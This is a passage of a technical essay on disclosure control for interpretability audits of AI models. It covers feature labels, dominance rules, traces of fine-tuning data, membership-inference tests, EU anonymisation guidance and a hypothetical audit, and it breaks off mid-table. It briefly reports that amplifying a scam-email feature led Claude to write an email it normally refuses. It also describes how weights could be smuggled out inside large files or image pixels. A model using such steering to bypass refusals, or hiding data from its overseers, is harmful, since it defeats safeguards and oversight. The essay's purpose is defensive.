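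Whether a firing rate of zero discloses anything depends on the reason for it. In Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder, about 65% of features were dead, meaning they did not fire on any of 10 million tokens. A zero for a dead feature reveals nothing about the texts. But if a feature for a rare disease fires on public medical articles and never on messages from a clinic's patients, a reader could conclude that probably none of the patients had mentioned the disease.

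Language models often write feature labels from the example texts, so the labels can repeat confidential details. Templeton and colleagues found features for individual people, including Margaret Thatcher and Rosalind Franklin. Labels naming these public figures are harmless, but a label that read "complaints about" followed by a private doctor's name would be disclosive. A label can also disclose the developer's secrets, for example by describing instructions to recommend an unreleased product. A person should therefore read every label before it is released.

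The strongest examples can also produce a misleading label. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature mostly fires on text unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues also sampled texts from bands across the whole range of strengths. A label based on such a sample should be more accurate and depend less on one extreme message.

### Counting sources instead of tokens

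The proposed minimum is ten independent sources per feature. To count them, the checker takes the distinct documents on which the feature fires and treats all documents by one person as a single source. The minimum applies to the feature's firing rate, label and direction.

Tokens from the same document are not independent sources. One person's 5,000-token letter can make a feature fire 5,000 times, and every firing depends on what that person wrote. Copies of a document also count as one source, so a feature that fires on 12 documents has only four sources if nine of them are copies of the same letter. Statistical checkers likewise count companies under common ownership as one.

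Templeton and colleagues found that a concept was more likely to have its own feature if it appeared often in a sample resembling the autoencoder's training data. Many copies of one letter in the training data could therefore produce a feature that describes a single person.

A program could find copies by merging any documents that share a passage of, say, 50 tokens. It would have to ignore public boilerplate, such as a standard legal notice, or it would merge documents from unrelated people. Exact matching also misses paraphrases, so a checker should read a sample of the documents when a feature has just over ten sources.

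### When one person dominates a feature

A feature can have enough sources and still mostly describe one person. Suppose a feature fires 5,000 times on the files of 41 patients. Forty of the patients have files that mention hospitals in passing, and most of the firings come from the other patient's long file about an unusual illness.

| Source | Firings | Average strength | Total activation | Share |
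|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patient's file | 1,000 | 18 | 18,000 | 90% |
| Files of 40 other patients | 4,000 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 10% |
| All files | 5,000 | 4 | 20,000 | 100% |

The feature easily passes the minimum of ten sources. But its strongest examples all come from one patient's file, so a label based on them would describe that patient's illness.

The proposed dominance rule is to add up the feature's activation for each person and refuse the feature if anyone accounts for more than 10% of the total. The patient with the unusual illness accounts for 90%, so the feature fails. Feature activations, unlike raw activations, are never negative, so these shares are easy to interpret.

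The share is also a rough guide to how much a person's text shaped the direction. In each training step, the squared error pulls *u*ᵢ by an amount proportional to

*a*ᵢ (*h* − *ĥ*)

A token on which the feature fires strongly has more influence than one on which it barely fires, unless the autoencoder already reconstructs the first token well.

Any feature that passes the 10% limit must have at least ten sources, since with nine or fewer, at least one would exceed 10%. Counting sources is still useful as a quick first check, and it is the only check available if the auditor recorded where a feature fired but not how strongly. Like the limit for probes, the 10% limit is a convention, and it may be too strict for rare features, which often depend on a few long documents.

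Leaving the dominant file out of the statistics would fix the firing rate but not the direction, because the direction was learned partly from that file. To fix the direction, the auditor would have to retrain the autoencoder without the file, and releasing both versions would allow differencing. The checker should therefore apply both rules to the texts used to train the autoencoder as well as those used to compute the statistics.

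### Traces of fine-tuning data

Both rules protect the people who wrote the texts, but activations can still reveal what the developer used to train the model, even when every input is public.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) covers 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, and six had learned to give bad advice. Six had learned to play a game that involved hiding a word, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

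The team ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts. They recorded the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens of each text, subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the differences at each position. This gave five vectors for each fine-tuned model.

The researchers read the vectors by inserting them into the model's calculations and checking which tokens it then ranked highest. Depending on the model, 20–80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning topic. Steering the models with the vectors also produced text resembling the fine-tuning data. When steered, a model trained on false facts about baking answered an unrelated request for a joke with something like a cake manual.

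GPT-5 then received these results and was asked to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. Another model graded its answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant that GPT-5 had identified the broad topic, and higher grades required specific details.

| Information given to GPT-5 | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results, no questions to the model | 82% | 24% |
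| Activation results, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The five vectors would pass the rules proposed so far. Each is an average over thousands of public texts, and together they use only five of the 409 positions allowed by the limit that protects the weights. They still reveal something about the fine-tuning data as a whole, so the disclosure most resembles class disclosure. Averaging over more texts only makes the trace of that data clearer.

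An auditor could disclose the trace without releasing any activation differences. If they published average activations for the same public texts before and after an update, a reader could subtract one set from the other, but would still need a suitable model to turn the result into words. If the auditor published the relevant tokens or the steered answers, anyone could read them.

These results probably overstate the risk for most commercial models. Minder and colleagues found that broad training for chat left little or no trace. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning text also weakened the traces. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5's average grade no longer exceeded 2, although some models also learned the false facts less well. The risk is greater for a model fine-tuned for a single client or task.

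A dictionary can reveal something about the larger body of text a model was originally trained on. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary with N live features was more likely than not to include a concept that appeared at least about once in every N tokens. Their largest dictionary had around 12 million live features, so a feature for an obscure name suggests that the name appeared at least about once in 12 million tokens. They could not tell whether the frequency that mattered was in the model's training data or the autoencoder's, because the two were very similar. A missing feature reveals less, since Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough but the team found features for only about 60% of them.

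### When the trace is the finding

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a developer has trained a chatbot to promote its own products. Evidence of fine-tuning on sales scripts would answer the question but also disclose the developer's training data.

Principles-based checking cannot settle this case, because it allows exceptions only for outputs that are not disclosive. The parties have to decide who is entitled to the information. One proposal is that they agree before the audit which questions the auditor may answer and how much detail each recipient may have. For example, the public could learn that the developer had trained the chatbot on promotional material, while a regulator could also see the scripts.

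Minder and colleagues' grading scale distinguishes a broad topic from its details, and the line between non-disclosive and disclosive outputs could be drawn there. For the baking model, the broad topic was cake-making, and the details included an instruction to bake at 450 degrees. Auditors can often support a finding with the broad topic alone.

An auditor looking for deception might also discover that the developer is preparing a model for a particular drug company. That is irrelevant to the audit's question, so the auditor should not disclose it. But if the developer tries to withhold the answer to an agreed question, the auditor could use the outside appeal already proposed.

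### Exporting the whole dictionary

A complete dictionary can be larger than the model it describes. Google's Gemma 2 2B has 2.6 billion weights and a hidden size of 2,304, a figure given in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). The largest dictionaries that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained for it in *Gemma Scope* have 1,048,576 features:

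1,048,576 × 2,304 ≈ 2.4 billion numbers

The encoder adds the same number again, so the whole file has nearly twice as many numbers as the model. None of them are the model's weights, but a dishonest auditor could hide a complete copy of the model in a file that large. Google didn't have this worry when it published these dictionaries because it had already released the weights.

Even an honestly made dictionary can disclose too much. The smallest dictionaries from Lieberum and colleagues have 16,384 directions, 40 times the proposed limit of 409 vectors. Labeled directions could also help someone translate between models, since Murphy and Brostow managed a partial translation with fewer than 600 named vectors. A full dictionary should therefore count as unsafe whenever the weights are secret.

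The arrangement of a model's feature directions shows how it categorises the world. Templeton and colleagues found that neighbouring directions usually stand for related concepts. A single "San Francisco" feature in their smallest dictionary split into two in the next and 11 in the largest. They published maps of these neighbourhoods but withheld the model's size and left the units off some plots.

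A map or a short list of neighbours reveals little about the weights, but a full table of similarities is riskier. If an auditor exports the exact similarity between every pair of 10,000 features from a model with *d* = 4,096, the table will normally have *d* linearly independent rows, which discloses the hidden size, as with logit vectors. The reader can also reconstruct every feature's direction, up to a shared rotation or reflection.

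Transcoders, which auditors use to build attribution graphs, need even more protection because they imitate part of the model. Some transcoders in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also include an extra matrix that captures the linear part of a layer's calculation. The proposed rule is to protect a transcoder the same way as the weights it imitates.

### Replacing confidential examples

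Public texts can often replace confidential examples. Templeton and colleagues took their examples from The Pile and Common Crawl, two standard research datasets, instead of Anthropic's internal training data. Neither dataset included the chat format used to fine-tune Claude, so the team warned that the examples might not clearly show what chat-related features do.

McDougall and colleagues' training method suggests a way to fill this gap. For chat models, they took users' prompts from public datasets and had the models write the replies. An auditor could choose examples from conversations produced this way, but the checker would still need to review the replies, because a model can repeat memorised text or a hidden system message.

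Showing only public texts as examples does not protect confidential texts that were used to train the autoencoder. Training the autoencoder only on public text solves that problem, but it may then miss the behaviour under investigation. A researcher reports in a reader comment on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* that an autoencoder trained only on chess data produced only chess features. An autoencoder trained on encyclopedia articles might have no feature for a fault that appears only in customer chats.

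The auditor can check inside the environment whether the replacements preserve the evidence. If a feature reaches a strength of 20 on confidential texts and 18 on public ones, the public examples probably show what it detects, but if it reaches only 3 on public texts, they may show something else. The auditor could report that the public examples reach "over 80%" of the maximum without releasing the maximum.

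A grader can provide further evidence. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate from 0 to 3 how well a feature's description matched the texts it fired on. An auditor could run a similar test on the confidential texts and release only the average rating, if the texts come from at least ten people and no one person accounts for too large a share of them.

Example texts, whether public or confidential, do not show that a feature affects the model's behaviour. Templeton and colleagues tested for such effects by fixing features at chosen strengths. When they set a scam-email feature to ten times its usual maximum, Claude wrote a scam email it would normally have refused to write. An auditor can run this kind of test on public prompts, so it may provide better evidence than a customer's message while disclosing less. The checker should still read the answers, since fixing a feature can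 also make the model output fine-tuning data.

Replacing confidential example text with invented text fails when the finding is about the confidential text itself. If a feature shows that a model has memorised a customer's letter, an invented letter cannot prove that it did. A regulator with permission to read the letter could inspect it inside the environment, and the public report could state that the model had memorised at least one customer's letter.

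## Testing an output before it is released

Several limits proposed so far, such as 409 positions for a weight matrix or a 10% share for one person, are conventions that no experiment supports. Instead of relying on a convention, a checker can sometimes attack the output before release and measure how much the attack recovers.

The checker has an advantage over a real attacker because the developer already holds the secret. Carlini and colleagues needed OpenAI to confirm the hidden sizes they had worked out, but a checker who runs the same attack inside the environment can score the result exactly against the true weights or texts. The checker can also rebuild the output without one text and see what changes.

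### Estimating a layer from an output

One proposed test measures how much of a weight matrix *W* a recipient could work out:

1. Collect everything the recipient will have, including earlier outputs and any vectors they can calculate.
2. Estimate *W* from that material without the new output.
3. Add the new output and estimate *W* again, using the best attack available.
4. Compare each estimate *Ŵ* with the true matrix. The relative error is |*Ŵ* − *W*|² / |*W*|², where |*W*|² is the sum of the squared weights.
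5. Use each estimate to predict the layer's outputs for new texts, and compare the predictions with the real outputs.

The improvement from step 2 to step 3 measures what the new output adds. In the tiny model *y* = 2*a* − *b*, the secret weights are (2, −1). Suppose that when several pairs of weights fit the records, the recipient picks the pair with the smallest sum of squares.

| Released records | Estimate | Relative error |
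|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 100% |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 1, *y* = 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 90% |
| The same, plus *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *y* = 2 | (2, −1) | 0% |

The fifth step can change the verdict. Suppose *a* and *b* are always equal in real use. The true model then gives *y* = 2*a* − *a* = *a*, and so does the estimate (0.5, 0.5). The estimate would therefore predict every real output perfectly despite a 90% error in its weights, and a competitor needs only those predictions for a working copy.

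With 200 pairs of inputs and outputs from a layer with *d* = 4,096, the error in the weights would be about 95% if the inputs pointed in random directions. The error in the predictions could be much lower, because real activations point in some directions more often than others. A developer could repeat the test with 100, 200, 400 and 800 pairs to find out how many are needed for useful predictions. The result would be a better basis for a limit than the present 10%.

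### Finding out which texts an auditor used

The second test is membership inference. For a probe, it could work like this:

1. Before the auditor starts, the checker randomly divides 2,000 suitable texts into two groups of 1,000 and keeps one group back.
2. The auditor fits the probe to the other group.
3. The checker fits many practice probes, each to a random half of all 2,000 texts. Every text is then in about half of them.
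4. For each text, the checker compares its score from the auditor's probe with its scores from practice probes that used it and from those that did not. If the score looks much more like the first kind, the checker flags the text as used.
5. The checker counts the flags in each group.

This is a version of the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), one of the strongest known. It is slow to run on large models because each practice model takes as long to train as the real one. A linear probe takes seconds to fit, so a checker can fit hundreds.

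The result of the last step should include more than the attack's overall accuracy. Suppose the attack flags 40 of the 1,000 texts the auditor used and one of the 1,000 others. It is right about only 52% of the texts, which is close to guessing, but 40 of its 41 flags are correct, so about 40 people are exposed.

The random division in the first step matters too. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of eight published collections of used and unused texts. An attack that did not use the model did better than the attacks under evaluation, because the two groups differed in other ways.

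### How secure data centres check trained models

Secure data centres first faced this problem when researchers asked to take out models trained on confidential records. Brännvall and colleagues report that an earlier study, based on interviews with twenty such centres, found no guidelines, mature processes or tools for assessing these models.

DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), produced by the GRAIMATTER project, gives three reasons why ordinary output checking fails for trained models. Even simple models are usually too big for a person to view easily, nobody can tell by looking at a model whether it is disclosive, and attackers may be able to work back from a model to its training data.

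The project recommends that centres withhold some of the data from researchers so that staff can use it to test the finished model. Staff with machine learning expertise should then run a range of checks, including simulated attacks. If a centre relies on limiting how many questions people can ask a released model, an outside party should test the limit. DARE UK also suggests that centres charge for this work and consider outsourcing the most technical parts.

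SACRO-ML, a software package from several of the researchers who built SACRO, warns users before training about settings that often lead to disclosure. After training, it runs attacks on the model, including LiRA and a "worst-case" attack that learns from records the checker already knows were or were not in the training data. A real attacker may not have this knowledge, so the worst-case attack can overstate what one would achieve.

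*A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models* (Preen and Smith, 2025) adds less computationally demanding stages before the attacks. The first stage uses only the training settings. Preen and Smith learned simple rules from one set of hospital records and used them on five other datasets to predict which settings would be among the riskiest 20%. Tree-based models sort records through a series of questions, and one rule flags deep trees that end in very small groups of records.

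The predictions were right 89–97% of the time, though a rule that never flagged anything would still be right 80% of the time. The rules did flag 78–98% of the riskiest settings, and avoiding those settings usually reduced accuracy little or not at all.

The second stage applies three familiar statistical rules to the trained model. It counts residual degrees of freedom, looks for small groups of records that get the same answer, and treats complete certainty about any record as class disclosure. Preen and Smith compared these checks with LiRA's results for about 73,600 combinations of model, settings and data. Models that failed all the checks almost always showed some vulnerability to the attack, but many models that passed them did too. The checks can therefore justify a refusal without the need to run an attack, but they cannot show that a model is safe.

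Even this evidence is weaker at the very low false alarm rates that matter most. At those rates, fewer than 1% of the attack results differed significantly from guessing, and among those results the checks no longer separated risky models from the rest.

A similar order would suit audits. The checker would first count equations, people and shares, which takes little computing, and refuse or correct any output that fails these checks. The checker would then attack only the outputs that pass but still carry a meaningful risk.

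### The European test for personal data

European data protection law applies to outputs that contain personal data but not to anonymous ones, so a checker may have to decide whether a probe or an average is anonymous.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because its weights may retain information about people (EDPB, 2024). For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting anyone's personal data from it, whether directly or through questions, must be "insignificant". Authorities have to judge this case by case. A probe fitted to customers' messages is a small model trained on personal data, so the same reasoning seems to apply to it.

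The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* go further, but the board does not appear to have published a final version. It adopted the draft on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October.

Under the draft, whether data is anonymous depends on who holds it. Patient records without names may be anonymous for a research institute that cannot identify anyone, even though they remain personal data for the hospital that supplied them. This supports the proposal to approve an output only for a named recipient. The checker must still consider where the output might go next. If the recipient is reasonably likely to pass it to someone who may be able to identify the people in it, the output is personal data for the recipient too.

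Several other points in the draft bear on audits:

- The likelihood of identification must be insignificant for every person in the data, so a good average is not enough.
- A contract that forbids identification can support technical protections but does not have the same weight as a legal ban. A developer therefore cannot rely on the auditor's contract alone.
- The EDPB cautions against assuming that nobody would be motivated to identify someone. That makes it harder to use some of Ritchie's chain-of-events reasoning.
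- An attack that correctly infers one employee's salary does not count if the attacker cannot tell which of the guesses is right.

The checker's exact score is of limited value because the checker knows which guesses are right and the recipient may not. A test should therefore also record whether the recipient could recognise a correct guess. Słowikowski and Majewski found that activation vectors stop matching after a wrong token, so a recipient of activations often could.

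**Comparing results with and without one person.** The draft also describes a test for whether an output reveals something about a particular person. The checker produces the output once from all the data and once without that person's records. If someone can draw a conclusion about the person only from the first version, the output relates to that person. But a bank can learn from old loans that people in a certain position often fail to repay, and apply this to a new customer who was never in the data. Doing so does not make the loan statistics personal data about the new customer.

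To test an average of activations, the checker could recompute it without each person in turn and try to infer something about that person by comparing the two averages. This uses differencing as a test, and the recomputed averages must never leave the environment.

The comparison can miss class disclosure. In another of the draft's examples, a manager learns that everyone on the team answered a survey and nobody gave the company culture more than 3 out of 5. The EDPB treats this as information about every member of the team. But removing one person's answer leaves the highest score at 3 or below, so a checker who only compared the tables with and without that answer might see no problem. The comparison has the same weakness for traces of fine-tuning data, because removing one document would hardly change them.

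The draft protects people but not the developer's trade secrets. The closest equivalent for weights is the comparison between steps 2 and 3 of the layer test, which removes the output instead of the person.

### When a failed attack means little

An attack can fail because the output is safe or because the attack was weak. According to the EDPB's opinion, passing a test is evidence only of resistance to the attacks that the tester tried. Brännvall and colleagues argue that testers should therefore validate their methods as laboratories do, and state how much leakage each test could have detected.

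The measured risk of disclosure can depend heavily on the choice of test. At a false alarm rate of 1%, one attack on a language model identified 18.9% of the training records when its practice model used data from the same source, but only 4.9% when the data came from a different but similar source. In another study, an attack identified 4% of the records overall at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, but it identified the most exposed record 99.9% of the time.

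Chance also limits a test. Suppose an attack wrongly flags one in 1,000 texts that the auditor did not use, and a checker runs it on 1,000 texts that the auditor did use. Even if the output reveals nothing, the checker should expect one flag on average, with an 8.0% chance of at least three and a 1.9% chance of at least four. If the checker wants less than a 5% risk of a false alarm, only four or more flags count as evidence of a leak.

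The detection limit is the smallest leak that the test would catch 95% of the time. It depends on how many of the exposed texts the attack can find:

| Share of exposed texts the attack finds | Exposed texts needed for reliable detection |
|---|---|
| All | About 7 |
| Half | About 14 |
| One in ten | About 68 |

A result of "no leak detected" could therefore leave several people exposed, or dozens if the attack is poor.

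A simpler calculation applies when the attack never gives a false alarm and has no successes at all. If it succeeds on each text with probability *q*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest value of *q* that is still plausible:

*q* ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 failures, the attack might still succeed on up to 0.3% of texts. To lower this limit to 0.01%, the checker would need 30,000 trials. The limit applies only to the attack that the checker ran, because a stronger attack could succeed more often on the same texts.

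Testing a single average over a small group shows almost nothing about how often an attack would succeed. If the average covers ten people and the attack identifies none of them, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 26%. (This figure comes from the exact formula, since 3/*n* is a little too high for small *n*.)

The checker could instead build 300 averages inside the environment, each from a different group of ten people, and attack them all. If none of the 3,000 trials succeeded, the limit would be about 0.1%, or somewhat higher because trials on the same average are not fully independent. The test would be evidence about averages of this kind, although an unusual person in the real group could still be at greater risk. It would also provide the missing experiment on whether ten people are enough.

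### Planted records

A checker can measure how sensitive an attack is by planting records, often called canaries, that the attack should find. For a probe, the checker could write 50 unusual texts, add them to the auditor's 1,000, and run the attack on the finished probe. If the attack finds none of the planted texts, its failure to find real ones is very little evidence that the probe doesn't reveal them.

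Suppose the attack finds 25 of the 50 texts. It then catches about half of the exposed texts, so the table gives a detection limit of about 14 people instead of seven. With only 50 texts, this estimate is rough, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 63%.

Planted texts are invented, so they do not endanger anyone's privacy, but they may change what the probe detects. If the auditor removes them and refits the probe, only the refitted version should be released. Comparing the two versions would reveal only the planted texts, but the checker would have tested only one version.

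The method assumes that the records of real people at risk resemble the planted ones. Goel and colleagues' invented words were easier to trace than ordinary messages, so an attack that finds such words may still miss a real customer. Planted records should therefore include imitations of the most unusual real texts as well as obvious oddities.

Even a well-known tool can fail this kind of validation. Anonymeter tests artificial data for privacy risks. Its developers copied a known share of real records into a dataset and checked whether the measured risk rose with that share. For one of the tool's three attacks, the measured risk did not rise with the share on two datasets.

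The layer test needs a similar control. With 4,097 independent pairs of inputs and outputs, the attack should recover the matrix almost exactly. If it doesn't, the software is faulty, and the attack's failure with 200 pairs is no reason to release them.

### Three kinds of evidence

Brännvall and colleagues distinguish formal evidence, which is a mathematical guarantee, from empirical evidence, which comes from attacks. Indirect evidence, such as training records, informs a judgement without measuring anything. Findata, the Finnish authority for the secondary use of health data, relies partly on indirect evidence. Anyone who wants to export a model must answer 28 questions about it, only one of which is about whether they have tested its resistance to attacks.

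Brännvall and colleagues leave open when each kind is enough. The last column of the table is a proposal for audits.

| Evidence | Example | Main weakness | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | A limit on the bits in a file | The limit may be too loose to help | The guarantee covers the secret and allows only a harmless amount of leakage |
| Empirical | A failed attack with planted records | A better attack may succeed | The output goes to a named recipient and the attack assumes at least that recipient's knowledge |
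| Indirect | The number of people behind a figure | It measures no leakage | The output is a simple, rounded summary of a familiar kind |

Counting the bits in an output file gives formal evidence of how much it can reveal about the weights, because no future attack can extract more bits than the file holds. Counting equations gives weaker evidence, because it rules out only exact recovery by one method and may not rule out a useful approximation.

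Publication calls for stronger evidence because nobody can withdraw a published file when a better attack appears. If no formal guarantee is available, the checker can test against a stronger attacker than anyone expects, such as one who knows every text except the target. This allows for recipients who know more than the checker assumed, but not for new attack methods. A failed attack should therefore not be enough on its own to justify publishing a vector built from confidential texts.

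Differential privacy, which Goel and colleagues used to protect steering vectors, is the main formal guarantee for people's texts, but it does not protect the model's weights. Under it, one person's data can change the odds of any result by at most a factor of *e*^ε, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, someone who thought there was a 50% chance that an average included a particular customer could become at most 73% sure, and someone who started at 1% could reach only 2.67%. The protection makes results less accurate, and it weakens with each further release from the same data. It must cover everything a person wrote, because a guarantee for single messages protects frequent users less.

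### Agreeing on the test in advance

The developer's checker may have an incentive to find a leak, since a successful attack gives the developer a respectable excuse to block an embarrassing result. If the checker tries 20 independent attacks on a harmless output, each with a 1.9% chance of a false alarm, there is a 32% chance that at least one will appear to succeed. An auditor who chose the attacks could instead pick weak ones and miss a real leak.

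Brännvall and colleagues recommend fixing the attacks, measures and criteria before the test and keeping the testers independent of those who decide on the release. One proposal for audits is that the developer and auditor agree on all three before the auditor starts work, and that whoever hears appeals can rerun the test. Whether the output passes or fails, the testers should also report the test's detection limit and the results for the most exposed people.

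The test has to take place while the developer still has the original texts. If the developer has deleted them by the time a customer asks whether a published probe exposed their message, nobody can repeat the comparison with and without that message.

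## A worked review of one audit's outputs

Several groups have built or designed systems that let an outsider test a model while each side keeps its secrets. The designers specify in detail which code may run but say much less about what the results may contain.

### How existing systems control what leaves

In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts that Google could not read, while AVERI could not see the model's weights. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Both sides load their material into a secure enclave, whose hardware encrypts everything in memory. Either side can hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out. After both sides approve the code, the enclave runs it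 and releases the result to whichever side they named in advance. The pilot fell short of this design in three ways. AVERI accepted some of Google's proprietary code without fully inspecting it. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published source. Google's own services also signed and verified the report of what software the enclave was running, so AVERI had to trust Google on that point.

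A diagram of the method shows only aggregate metrics going to the evaluator, but in the pilot, AVERI decrypted the model's answers and its staff graded them. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), and nobody published a score.

Trask and colleagues do not describe a test for whether a result reveals a secret. The pilot hardly needed one, because a model's ordinary answers reveal little about its weights. But if both sides had approved a program that returned activations, the enclave would have released them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that Google could not see the responses. Google therefore could not have checked the activations before their release.

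In a double-blind audit of model internals, the output rule would therefore have to be part of the code that both sides approve. For example, a program that calculates accuracy by topic could merge any topic that has fewer than ten people before it returns the table. This proposal might also save time, because auditors could reuse a standard set of such programs, and Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck.

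*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for ICML 2026, proposes a system for studying model internals. Evaluators would use a fixed interface that provides "analytical signals" without the weights, and a "governed egress pipeline" would limit how much they could extract. The abstract doesn't give a limit for any kind of output, and the interface has yet to be built and tested.

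Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has shown that outsiders can already study activations in an enclave. It studied GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights, using vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies out activations as each layer runs. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports a slowdown of 33–38% from the enclave, with 33% for GLM-5.1. Most of the slowdown occurs because vllm-lens turns off a shortcut that lets the graphics chip replay a recorded series of instructions. With the shortcut on and no vllm-lens, the enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by 7%.

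McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the enclave platform, mention controls that restrict and monitor exports, but do not explain what the controls allow. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, discuss differential privacy for outputs, slower connections to prevent large-scale theft, and logs that nobody can alter. A checker could use all of these and still need a rule for deciding whether to release a particular probe.

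### Eight requests

The hypothetical audit can show how the proposed rules work together. All its figures are invented, and the decisions are proposals.

The model answers customers' questions for a chain of shops. It has a hidden size of 4,096, 32 layers, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and eight billion weights, and the developer has published none of these figures. The auditor has used four sets of texts:

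- 1,000 customer conversations for building a probe and a steering vector. The auditor labelled 500 of them, from 140 customers, as deceptive and the other 500, from 260 other customers, as honest.
- 600 conversations from another 240 customers, for testing the probe.
- 200 secret test prompts.
- 4,200 public questions.

The auditor recorded activations at the end of layer 16. They want to take eight files back to their office and publish the first two. In Ritchie's terms, all eight are unsafe for at least one secret, so the checker has to examine each one.

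| Request | Main secret at risk | Treated as | Decision | Safer substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy table | Facts about customers | Table of frequencies | Approve after a change | Merged rows |
| Plot of scores | Facts about customers | Individual records | Refuse | Histogram |
| Probe | Customers' text, hidden size | Small trained model | Approve for the auditor's office only | Error rates |
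| Steering vector | Customers' text | Difference of two averages | Refuse this version | Version that leaves out ten customers |
| 200 activation vectors | System message, weights | Copies of text, and equations | Approve 175, recorded again | Results calculated on site |
| Heat map | Customer's text | Copy of the text | Refuse | Percentage over many conversations |
| Feature page | Customers' text | Frequency, vector and extreme values | Approve after a change | Public examples |
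| Full logits | Hidden size, output matrix | Equations | Refuse | One percentage |

### The accuracy table and the plot

The accuracy table also shows how often the model deceived people:

| Topic | Conversations | Customers | Deceptive | Probe correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 310 | 140 | 150 | 291 |
| Deliveries | 240 | 96 | 100 | 223 |
| Warranties | 50 | 4 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 600 | 240 | 300 | 564 |

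The warranty row fails the rule, which requires ten people, because only four customers wrote about warranties. A checker who counted conversations instead of people would approve every row, because the smallest has 50 conversations. The warranty row is also a class disclosure, because anyone who knows that a neighbour is in the data and wrote about a warranty can tell that the model deceived the neighbour.

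The checker asks the auditor to merge deliveries with warranties, because a reader could work out a blank row by subtracting the other two from the total. The new row covers 290 conversations from 100 customers, of which 52% were deceptive, and the probe was right on 94%. The auditor may publish it in whole percentages. Readers will no longer learn that the problem was worst for warranties. If that matters to the audit, the auditor could look for more customers who asked about warranties.

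The plot has one dot for each of the 600 conversations, showing its length and probe score. The longest conversation has 9,200 tokens and the next longest has 3,100, so one dot is far from the rest. A member of the shop's staff might well remember a conversation that long, and could then see that the probe rated it deceptive. This is plausible enough to justify refusing the plot. A histogram of the scores would show how well the probe separates the two groups without showing any single conversation. The checker merges any bar that represents fewer than ten customers.

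An image file can also disclose more than the picture shows. Some formats store the coordinates of every dot, so a reader can open the file in a text editor and copy exact values that are impossible to read from the picture. Images made of pixels can hide data, because changing the last bit of each colour value makes no visible difference. With three colour values per pixel, an image of 1,000 by 800 pixels could hide 2.4 million bits this way, or 150,000 of the model's weights at 16 bits each. The checker should therefore take only the height of each bar from the auditor and draw the histogram with the checker's own software.

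### The probe and the steering vector

The auditor fitted the probe's 4,097 coefficients to only 1,000 conversations, so the usual minimum for residual degrees of freedom does not help. The checker first uses the proposed dominance measure to calculate each customer's share of the probe. The largest share is 6%, within the 10% limit.

Next, the checker runs a membership inference attack with a false alarm rate of one in 1,000. The attack flags two of the 1,000 conversations, fewer than the four that would be evidence of a leak. It finds half of the planted records, so its detection limit is about 14 conversations.

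That is enough to approve the probe for the auditor's office, since the auditor already knows the hidden size. Competitors do not know it, and a failed attack is not enough to justify publishing the probe. The public report can give the probe's error rates instead.

The steering vector is a difference of means. The auditor took home a first version in week 2, but has since found that one customer's six conversations were mislabelled as deceptive and removed them. Judged alone, the corrected version passes, because the deceptive average still covers 139 customers and none of them dominates it.

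The problem is the first version. Call the two vectors *v*₁ and *v*₂, and the honest average *m*₀. The deceptive average covers 500 conversations in the first version and 494 in the second, so

(500 *v*₁ − 494 *v*₂) / 6 + *m*₀

is the average activation for the six conversations that the auditor removed. All of them came from one customer. The more careful the correction, the more precisely it exposes the person it concerns.

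The proposed rule requires two versions to differ by the texts of at least ten people, so the auditor could remove nine more customers, chosen at random from those with about six deceptive conversations each. Each of the ten customers would then account for about 10% of the roughly 60 conversations removed. If the other nine had only one conversation each, the first customer would account for 6 of the 15 removed, or 40%, and would still dominate the difference. The new vector would also differ from the probe by ten people, since the probe uses the original 1,000 conversations.

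### The 200 vectors and the ledger

The auditor states that the 200 vectors came from the last tokens of the secret test prompts, one per prompt. A program checks this by running the prompts through the model again. The vectors match only when the developer's hidden system message comes before each prompt, so each vector counts as a copy of both the system message and the prompt. The auditor doesn't have permission to take the system message home, so they switch that message off and record the vectors again.

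The checker then turns to the ledger, a list of everything that anyone has taken out of the model. These are the entries for layer 16, with the new request at the end:

| Output | Recipient | Texts behind it | Positions | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
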